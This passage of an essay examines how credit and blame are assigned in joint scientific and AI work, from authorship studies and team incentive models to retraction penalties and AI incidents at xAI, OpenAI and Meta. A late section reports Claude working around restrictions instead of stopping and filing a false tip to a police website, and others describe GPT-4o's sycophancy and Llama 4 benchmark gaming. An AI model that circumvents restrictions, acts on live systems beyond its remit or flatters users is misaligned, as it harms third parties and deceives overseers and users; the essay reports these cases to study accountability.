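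People may overestimate their share of the blame as well. In a 1979 study that Schroeder describes, husbands and wives claimed too much responsibility for housework, and also for starting arguments and making a mess. That fits the idea that people remember their own actions best. An honest engineer might therefore accept too much of the blame for a fault. The couples' jobs were not at stake, however, so the result may not hold for engineers questioned by an investigator.

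People claim less credit when they think about their colleagues first. Business students claimed less after writing down the names of the others in their study group, and Lepper's participants claimed less when they had to show their claims to their teammates, especially after discussing them. But *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) found that people who had done a lot became less satisfied, and less keen to work with the group again, after considering what the others had done.

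Self-reported percentages would not work for a large AI report. If each of the 3,295 people listed for Gemini 2.5 claimed only 0.1% of the work, the claims would total about 330%. Specific questions are easier to answer accurately. In Lepper's experiment, 70% of participants gave themselves more credit than the outsiders did, but only 36% also placed themselves too high in the group's ranking. A question like "Who configured the filter?" is easier still, and someone tracing a fault needs the answer.

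### What the files reveal

Researchers have recently begun to look for evidence in scientists' own files. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define their own shortcuts, called macros. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) attributes a macro in a joint paper to the coauthor whose earlier papers contain it. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, 40 macros matched Lindner's earlier work and 8 matched Huber's, so the method credits Lindner with five sixths of the writing and Huber with one sixth.

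Yang and colleagues collected 1.6 million LaTeX files and estimated who wrote what in about 731,000 multi-author papers. First authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion.

To test the method, they compared it with nearly 1,300 published contribution statements. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had declared that they wrote, but it identified only 69% of those who had declared writing. The comparison is a little circular because the method is meant to improve on such statements, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong. A better test used the editing histories of two papers from Overleaf, a website for writing LaTeX together. The correlation between edits and macros was moderate, at 0.50. With only 14 pairs of figures, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

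The method works badly for a student writing a first paper, who has no earlier macros to match. People also copy macros from their collaborators, and someone who rewrites the whole argument in ordinary sentences may leave no macros. The method detects only writing, so it would miss the student who collected the blood-pressure measurements, however long that took.

Programming leaves better records of who did what, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, keeps a history of commits (saved sets of changes) and the account that made each one. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) linked 138,596 articles to their code on GitHub. Usernames often look nothing like the names in a byline, so the researchers matched accounts to authors with a model trained on 2,999 pairs that people had checked by hand.

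They then focused on 19,900 articles with typical team sizes where programming did not continue long after publication. In 28.6% of these, at least one code contributor matched none of the authors. The abstract overstates this by saying that nearly 30% of articles have "non-author code contributors". When the researchers looked up 200 of the unmatched people, only 39% were clearly not authors. Another 30.5% were probably authors whom the model had failed to match, and the remaining profiles had too little information to tell.

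If the same proportions applied to articles, between 11% and 20% would have a code contributor missing from the byline. This is a crude estimate, because some articles have several unmatched contributors, and Brown and colleagues don't generalise from so small a sample. Not everyone missing from a byline deserved to be an author. Most of the clear non-authors had changed code, not just documentation, but even the busiest quarter made only around a tenth of a project's commits.

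Commit records also leave out contributors. If four people write a program and one uploads it, the history shows one contributor, and junior staff without access to the project may not appear at all. About 70% of first authors had committed code, compared with only 8% of last authors. Last authors who committed no code may still have planned the study or found the money for it.

### Five kinds of gaming

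Much of the inaccuracy so far is probably innocent. People can also game a record deliberately, in several ways.

| What people do | Example from the drug trial | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Add honorary names | The head of department becomes an author for reading the final draft | About 43% of social science papers, under ICMJE's rule |
| Omit names | The statistician does the analysis but isn't an author | About 3% of social science papers |
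| Claim every role | The head claims validation, supervision and editing for reading the draft | Not measured |
| Exchange or sell authorship | The clinician adds a friend, who returns the favour on another paper | Not measured |
| Shape work to pass a threshold | The head changes one paragraph in order to qualify | Not measured |

The figures for honorary and omitted names come from *And the credit goes to …* (Pruschak and Hopp, 2022), a survey that asked 2,222 social scientists who did what on their latest paper. Fewer than 5% of those contacted took part, and the answers again depend on one author's memory of what the others did.

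As in the health sciences, ICMJE's strict rule accounts for much of the higher figure. Pruschak and Hopp's figures imply more than 1,400 honorary authors on the 1,881 papers, but only 134 of them had done nothing. Many of the others were probably listed because of confusion about the rules. When Pruschak and Hopp described an imaginary project, about 29% of respondents gave authorship to a student assistant who had only helped to collect data. In another, a professor did just enough to qualify, and 71% of respondents listed that professor when the main author was also a professor, but only 62% did when the main author was a postdoc.

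Some teams leave contributors off the author list. A drug company may pay a freelancer to write a favourable article and omit the writer's name to hide the payment. Price wanted credit divided equally to deter padding, but equal division gives authors another motive to leave people out, because dropping the student from the drug trial would raise each remaining author's share from 25% to 33%.

*Women are credited less in science than men* compares administrative records of who belonged to research teams with the names on the teams' articles and patents. It found that women were significantly less likely than their male colleagues to be named. Researchers who described their experiences often said that other people didn't know about women's work, or ignored it. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, but the byline looks the same whether a professor forgets a technician or leaves her out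 on purpose.

It is hard to measure how often people claim roles they barely performed, because that requires an independent record of what they did. In the Croatian test, co-authors ticked more boxes for themselves than the corresponding authors had ticked for them, and some were probably exaggerating. But if a head of department claims "supervision" after one meeting, nobody can prove the claim false, because the term is too vague.

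Trading authorship is equally hard to detect, though some publication records look suspicious. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the data company Clarivate excluded 432 people from its list of highly cited researchers because they published so much. Between 2019 and 2024, more than 9,000 researchers outside physics published at least 72 papers in a single year, or one every five days. John Ioannidis, who studies such authors, suspects gift authorship in some cases and "spurious cartels" in others.

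A high count doesn't prove that anyone traded favours. Some of these researchers run large laboratories or belong to many collaborations, and in one Italian analysis their papers had more impact than those of comparable colleagues. Businesses known as paper mills also sell places in the byline of ready-made papers, and some universities are suspected of paying researchers who work elsewhere to list the university as an affiliation.

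Some of these tactics wouldn't work in an AI report. An employer compiles the list, so engineers can't easily sell places on it or trade them with friends at other companies. Honorary names are much easier to add, because readers can't spot them in a list that gives no roles or rule for inclusion. People can claim every role only if the list gives roles, and in that case a manager may decide who gets an impressive title. Developers routinely leave data annotators off the list. Nobody has published a test like the Croatian one for an AI developer's list, so outsiders can't estimate how many entries are wrong.

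A rule for inclusion makes honorary names harder to justify but gives people a threshold to aim for. Meta's rule for Llama 3 required people to have worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration. On a 15-month project, an engineer who finished a task in eleven weeks would have had a good reason to find two more weeks of work. There is no evidence that anybody at Meta did this, and it would have done little harm, but thresholds do more harm when they affect what people produce.

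### Co-authorship for a hard question

Humanity's Last Exam is a test for AI models that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. They asked experts around the world for very difficult questions, offered $500,000 in prizes, and gave co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the final version has 2,500 questions. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading AI models failed to answer it correctly and human reviewers then approved it.

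A model may fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong, so keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share of faulty ones. If experts send in 100 questions, five of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 76 of the 95 sound ones, then 19 sound questions survive along with all five faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, although nobody cheated. Reviewers might have caught such errors, but their instructions didn't require them to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

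In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The organisers' review of a similar group of questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas and of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms.

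Someone who wanted to be a co-author needed a question that beat the models and passed a short review, and had little to gain from spending another week checking the answer. These audits don't show that contributors wrote bad questions on purpose. Experts make mistakes, and some of the disputed answers may be defensible.

The contribution record was unusually good because the published data set lists who submitted each question, so anyone who doubts the answer about oganesson can find out whom to ask. That makes the exam easier to correct, but the organisers still published the question.

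### Commits, experiment logs and approvals

Much of the work at AI developers is recorded as it happens, so they don't have to rely on what their staff remember. The code has a history of commits. Experiment logs record which account started a training run, when, and with what settings. Approval systems record who authorised a change or a release. An investigator looking into the Polish answer could use these records to find out when Ines configured the filter for English, and whether Wen had finished her tests by then.

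Git records are harder to invent afterwards than a contribution statement. Git, the system most programmers use to track their code, calculates an identifier for each commit from its contents and the previous commit's identifier. Anyone who altered an old commit would change every later identifier, and colleagues with earlier copies could notice. The names are less secure because Git accepts whatever name a programmer's computer supplies, so a company that wants reliable names must check who is logged in or require a digital signature.

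Logs can be especially good evidence that something did not happen. If nobody had opened the Polish test results when Peter approved the release at 16:02, it is hard to believe a later statement that the reviewers had considered them carefully. A log showing that Peter had opened them would not prove that he read them.

Counting entries is a poor way to measure work. In the Overleaf histories that Yang and colleagues examined, the most active author made 533 edits, which could have been improvements to the argument or changes to punctuation. If managers reward commits, programmers can split one change into ten. An engineer who saves a training run by correcting a single line will appear to have done less than a colleague who reformats a thousand files. Some important work leaves no entry, such as a conversation in which someone notices that two teams have made opposite assumptions.

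AI agents make these records harder to interpret. An agent that works through Karim's account can make hundreds of commits under his name overnight. Someone reading the history can't tell whether Karim wrote a reward rule, approved it after careful thought or never saw it. The company could give agents their own accounts and record who started each agent, what it was told to do and who accepted the result. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line serves a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

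Outsiders usually can't see any of this. Brown and colleagues could study so many projects only because the scientists had made their code public, but a company can keep its logs private unless a court or regulator demands them. It can also publish only the entries that support its account, or routinely delete old logs before anyone asks for them.

A company could make later tampering with its logs easier to detect by giving an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of them on the day of a release. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The auditor wouldn't learn what the logs contained, but could later check that the company had produced the same ones. The fingerprint wouldn't help with anything the company never logged, such as a phone call in which Olga told Wen not to bother with Polish.

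## Where blame lands when joint work fails

If Olga made that phone call and nobody recorded it, outsiders will probably blame Wen for the missing Polish tests. Blame also matters before anything goes wrong, because people check joint work more carefully when they expect to suffer for its mistakes.

### Why shared credit weakens checking

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who share the proceeds of joint work when nobody can see how hard each of them tried. Suppose the drug trial's four authors each decide how much effort, e, to put into checking the paper. Checking adds e to the value of the result and places a burden of e²/2 on the person who does it, so each unit of effort is harder than the last.

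An author who received the full value of her own checking would gain e − e²/2, which is largest when e = 1. If the four split the value equally, she gains only e/4 − e²/2, which is largest when e = 1/4. In a team of N people, each receives 1/N of the value and chooses e = 1/N. Total checking is then 1 for a team of any size, so the 3,295 people listed for Gemini 2.5 would together do as much checking as one person working alone.

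Dividing the proceeds more cleverly doesn't help. Border (2004) gives a full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, but an example shows the idea. Suppose all four authors are checking as much as they should, and one considers doing slightly less, which would make the result worth $1,000 less. At that level of effort, the last bit of checking is worth only slightly more than the trouble it takes, so she would save herself nearly $1,000 worth of trouble. To deter her, the rule must reduce her share by about $1,000. But nobody can see who slacked, so it must reduce all four shares by that much, or $4,000 in total. A rule that always pays out exactly what the team produced can't do this, because the team produced only $1,000 less.

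The solution is to stop paying the team exactly what it produces. In the drug trial, full checking by all four is worth 4 and costs each of them 0.5. If each gets a bonus of 0.9 when the value reaches 4 and nothing when it falls short, each does better by checking fully as long as the others do. Someone outside the team has to keep the money when the team misses the target, and Holmstrom thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. But if the value comes to 3.9, the owner keeps all of it, which makes the owner a poor judge of whether the team met the target.

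Counting a paper in full for every author also makes the total credit larger or smaller than what the team produced. In this model, nobody's credit shrinks when they share it, so everyone checks fully (e = 1), but the team also loses nothing by adding the head of department. Dividing the credit discourages extra names but weakens checking. No rule based only on the number of names can avoid both problems, because people check fully only if their credit doesn't depend on how many others are listed, and then adding another name doesn't reduce their credit.

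Holding everyone fully to blame doesn't encourage people to add their names, because nobody wants to be blamed. This supports the British rule that managers who share a post are each fully accountable, though the rule may lead good people to refuse the post.

The model leaves out, among other things, that researchers also check their work out of pride or concern for patients, and that four people who check the same table don't find four times as many errors. Its most important assumption here is that nobody can see individual effort. A log showing who reran the statistician's code would let a journal or an employer reward that person directly, which is a stronger argument for recording checks than for recording tasks.

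A team can even deter carelessness without knowing who was careless. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one person when the result is bad. The fines can go to the person spared, so the money stays within the team, and people who dislike risk will work hard to avoid the gamble. But this works only if nobody can guess who will be spared, and in science that is often easy to guess.

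### Who pays after a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers that they should no longer rely on that paper. The retraction does not change the quality of the authors' earlier work, so a fall in citations to that work shows how much the authors' reputations have suffered.

In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) used retractions to study how blame spreads within teams. They studied 276 retracted papers by teams whose members had no other retractions, excluding cases in which the authors had reported the error themselves. They matched each of the 732 authors' 12,290 earlier papers with two papers from the same field and year that had almost the same citations up to the retraction. Compared with these matches, the average author's earlier papers lost 10.8% of their yearly citations.

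Eminent authors, those in the top tenth by h-index, lost little or nothing. Ordinary authors lost more when they had an eminent co-author. Their earlier papers lost 15.2% more than those of an eminent author with an eminent co-author. But ordinary authors whose co-authors had all never published before lost 88% less than those with no such co-authors.

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that readers are trying to work out who made the mistake. Suppose the student and the head of department wrote the drug trial alone, and that careful researchers make a ruinous mistake in 1% of papers and careless ones in 10%. Before the retraction, readers are 99% sure that the head is careful but only 50% sure that the student is, because they have never heard of the student. By the rules of probability, after the retraction they should be 98% sure that the head is careful and 16% sure that the student is.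 If the student had written the paper with another unknown, they should be 30% sure that the student is careful.

These readers are being reasonable, but they still don't know who did what. If the head made the mistake, the student still gets the blame. Eminent authors also have less incentive to check the work, even though their checking might be the most useful, because they can expect readers to suspect somebody else.

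Two results suggest that eminent authors are blamed less because of their reputation, not because they plan the research and leave the error-prone analysis to others. Adjusting for authors' positions in the byline made almost no difference. Authors who became eminent only between publication and retraction also escaped most of the damage, at least when eminence was measured by publications or h-index. Their part in the paper was fixed before they became eminent, so their later reputation must have protected them.

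Eminence protects scientists less when it is obvious who was at fault. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) compared scientists, usually the heads of research groups, across retractions and found that citations to their earlier work fell by about 10% on average. The drop was larger for eminent scientists after fraud or misconduct, but the study found no such difference after honest errors. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' findings, because a famous scientist caught faking data can't benefit from readers' doubts about who did it, and has more reputation to lose.

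### Innocent co-authors and careers

Some co-authors suffer even when investigators clear them. In the preprint *Costly Collaborations*, Mongeon and Larivière (2014) followed co-authors of 293 biomedical papers retracted for fraud or error between 1996 and 2006. They excluded anyone identified as responsible in retraction notices or investigations, and compared the rest with researchers who published other papers in the same journal issues. The table shows how many published nothing in the next five years.

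| Position in the byline | After fraud | After error | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 22% | 11–15% |
| Middle | 28% | 22% | 15–25% |
| Last | 21% | 12% | 5–7% |

The figures for the comparison group are ranges because the preprint's percentages don't match its counts. It reports 12.1% overall, but 358 people out of 1,862 is 19%. Whether we use the percentages or the counts, innocent first and last authors left more often after a fraud than the comparison group did, though the fraud group had only 45 first authors. The difference may be small for middle authors, and it may not exist after an error.

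The people who kept their names on papers also published less. After a fraud, the median innocent first author's yearly output fell by 65%, but it didn't change in the comparison group. Those responsible for fraud fared worse, with 45 of 79 publishing nothing in the following five years. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* also found that most of 44 faculty members published less after a US government office named them in a misconduct finding.

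Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, examined a much larger group, 14,579 authors of 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. That percentage excludes the many retracted authors who were still publishing. Some of those who stopped would have done so anyway, but when Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar people who had no retraction, the retracted authors stopped earlier.

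Early-career authors and those whose retractions attracted a lot of attention online were much more likely to leave. Surprisingly, authors who stayed kept more of their old collaborators and found more new ones over the next five years than comparable scientists did, but the collaborators they kept tended to be less senior and less productive.

So reputation matters a good deal when outsiders don't know who made the mistake, and rank matters partly because junior people have less reputation and less secure jobs. Evidence that blame follows contribution is weaker. First authors often do the most work but are also often the most junior, so their heavy losses in Mongeon and Larivière's data may reflect their contribution or their rank.

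Many journals now print contribution statements, but nobody seems to have compared retractions of papers with and without one, so it is unclear whether they change where blame lands. The nearest evidence comes from cases where one person had several papers retracted, each with different co-authors, which makes it obvious whom to suspect. Jin and colleagues found that in these cases the common author lost many citations, that standing made no clear difference, and that the innocent co-authors' earlier papers gained citations.

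That suggests clear information about who was responsible protects reputations, but it doesn't necessarily protect careers. The innocent co-authors in Mongeon and Larivière's study published less even though they had been cleared. A student whose supervisor has faked data still loses the paper, the supervisor's reference and perhaps the funding. In the drug trial, a CRediT statement would probably direct suspicion away from the student and towards the statistician, but it wouldn't help the student replace the retracted paper before the next job application.

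### Three explanations for Grok

Companies can influence where blame falls more easily than co-authors can, because they usually publish the first account of a failure and control the records behind it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a different explanation for each of three failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

In February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. It told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, replied that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk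 was not involved. In another post, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he said he wished the employee had talked to him first.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't explain why one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval. An employee who fully understood xAI's culture could have made the same mistake. Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt and xAI reversed the change as soon as they complained. Publishing the prompt did help, but the public was the first to review the change, after it had taken effect.

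Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

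Many people remember this as the work of a rogue employee. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the only source it quotes for the phrase is a reply that Grok generated. Grok had no information about who had edited its prompt unless somebody had supplied it. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee was responsible, but it didn't identify anyone. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

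xAI's remedies were to publish the prompts on GitHub, add checks on changes and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. All of these change the procedure, so xAI evidently thought the procedure was at least part of the problem.

After Grok posted Nazi references in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path", according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and removed the outdated code. Soon afterwards, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2025) asked which checks xAI had introduced after May, and whether the May and July changes had gone through its normal process.

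An unnamed employee is convenient to blame. Nobody can ask the February employee whether a manager suggested the change, or whether colleagues routinely edited the prompt without permission. Naming them publicly would have been worse, since it would have exposed them to harassment over a decision that the company's own system allowed. xAI could instead have published the job titles of the people who were supposed to approve prompt changes and explained how this change got past them.

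### OpenAI's testers and the flattering update

OpenAI, by contrast, blamed no individual when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Its account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes in some detail how this happened.

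The update combined several training changes. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This resembles the gap between Wen's tests and Ines's filter.

OpenAI also had a chance to catch the sycophancy before launch. The model did well in automated tests and a small trial with users, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy specifically, so these testers had only their impressions to set against the good results. OpenAI launched the model anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

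The decision was defensible by the standards OpenAI was using, so those standards deserve more attention than the people who applied them. If a tester's vague unease can never outweigh a good score, testers can usefully report only problems that somebody has already thought to measure. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even without numerical evidence.

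A contributor list would have added little to OpenAI's explanation. It might have shown who designed the rewards and who ran the tests, but it would have been more useful to know who heard the testers' doubts, who decided to go ahead, and whether any tester could have stopped the launch. OpenAI refers to all of these people as "we", so outsiders learned a lot about how the system failed but nothing about who might approve the next update on similar grounds.

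### A missing name on Llama 4

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, began with an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The post, apparently by a Meta employee, alleged that managers had proposed mixing test questions into the later stages of training to improve the model's scores. The writer claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

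Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, publicly denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to early problems in the software that various services used to run the model. The anonymous writer offered no evidence that outsiders could check, and nobody has shown that the allegation about training was true.

A separate complaint was better founded. Meta had advertised Llama 4's high position on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The version Meta submitted was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer. The experimental version had ranked second, and the public version later ranked around 32nd.

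In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun hadn't run the team, and he wasn't neutral because he had disagreed with Meta's direction, but he was well placed to hear what had happened. He also said Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

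If LeCun is right, blame inside Meta fell on hundreds of people, most of whom presumably had no say in which version went to LMArena. This is close to Thompson's worry about holding only an organisation responsible. A record of who chose that version and who approved the announcement would have let Zuckerberg be more selective about whom he blamed.

A contributor list doesn't show why a name is missing. Asking to be left off is one of the few ways an employee can refuse to vouch for a result, but readers can't distinguish someone who refused from someone who worked too little to qualify. Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report listing its contributors, so there was no list to leave a name off. A developer could preserve this information by letting contributors record an objection without losing credit for their work.

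### When the model takes the action

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

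Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That remedy suggests that the cause was partly the model's behavior and partly how people had set up the tests. A model that works around restrictions can't file a police tip without a connection to the police website, and a connection is less dangerous if somebody reads the logs the same day.

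Naming the model is accurate but doesn't settle who is accountable, and neither would listing the people who trained it. The police complained about a delay, and whoever was responsible for monitoring the evaluation would be best able to answer that complaint. That person may have had nothing to do with training.

| Incident | Whom or what the developer blamed | Main kind of cause | Most useful missing entry in a public record |
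|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An unnamed employee | One act that no rule prevented | Who had to approve prompt changes |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised modification | One act that got around a rule | How it passed the review, and who ran the review |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The company's own decision | An interaction, then a decision rule | Who weighed the testers' doubts |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Nobody for the training allegation, which Meta denied | A decision about which version to submit | Who chose the version for LMArena |
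| Claude, reported October 2026 | The model's actions | An interaction between the model and the test set-up | Who gave it internet access and who monitored it |

The classifications depend largely on what the developers chose to publish. xAI's explanation for February might look more like a decision rule if outsiders could see how often other employees had changed the prompt on their own. Still, the most useful entry in every row concerns someone who approved, checked or monitored the work.

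### The case for not punishing mistakes

Many software companies investigate failures through blameless reviews. Google's engineers popularised the practice with *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on how the company keeps its services running. The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake possible. They may still record that Ines configured the filter for English, but they then ask why her company's procedures let an English-only filter pass, and her job isn't at stake.

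The main argument for this is that a company can fix only the mistakes it knows about. Suppose Ines realises a week after the launch that her filter misses Polish, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else will trace the fault to her. If the company dismisses whoever caused such a fault, she is certain to lose her job if she reports the fault, but has an 80% chance of keeping her job if she says nothing. If reporting carries no penalty, she has no reason to keep quiet until someone is poisoned.

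Aviation has used a version of this bargain since 1976. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The bargain doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

In science, readers appear to forgive authors who report problems in their own papers. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) looked at 667 retracted papers and found that citations to the authors' earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year when somebody else had reported the problem, but did not fall significantly when the authors had reported it themselves. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations either way, so readers had noticed the retractions.

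This doesn't prove that authors were forgiven because they owned up. People may be more willing to report an honest mistake than fraud, so readers may have been responding to the kind of error rather than the admission. Only about 22% of the retractions in the database were self-reported, so most authors either didn't find the error or didn't expect to be forgiven.

### The case for personal consequences

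If nobody suffers for a mistake, Holmstrom's problem returns, because careful checking is tiring and brings the checker little benefit. Blameless reviews work best for people who were trying to do their jobs. They make less sense for somebody who ignored a warning in order to get a bonus, and calling that a weakness in the process lets the person do it again.

If Ines hides an error, there is a 20% chance that it will be discovered, so reporting is the better option for her as long as the penalty for a reported error is less than a fifth of the penalty for a hidden one. The company can therefore punish concealment heavily and honest reports lightly or not at all. Better logs also help. If they raise the chance of discovery to 80%, she has a reason to report even if she expects a fairly serious penalty for doing so.

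It also helps to separate the people who investigate from the people who punish, as American aviation does. Engineers will be more open with an investigator who can't pass their names to a manager. The investigator can still use the approval records and the engineers' accounts to establish that Olga knew about the missing tests. A different body, such as the board, can then decide what should happen to her.

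The greater danger is a company that is strict with its junior staff and blameless towards its executives. A company can easily drift into this because an engineer's mistake can often be traced to a date, a commit and a username, while a decision to give testers too little time is spread over months of meetings. The retraction studies suggest that outsiders will accept this, since they tend to suspect the person they have never heard of. A company that announces that an unnamed employee acted alone is asking the public to make the same inference.

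One test for a scapegoat is whether removing the person would have prevented the failure. If xAI had never hired the employee it blamed in February, somebody else could still have changed the prompt without approval. But the tests would probably have caught the poison recipe if Olga hadn't told Wen to skip Polish. Investigators who applied this test would spend less time on Wen and more on Olga, though only if somebody told them about the phone call.

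Wen might reasonably be afraid to do that. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. But it protects only reports of violations of SB 53 itself and of catastrophic dangers, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. It probably would not have covered the person who complained about Llama 4's test scores. It might not cover Wen either, unless skipping the Polish tests also violated her company's published safety framework.
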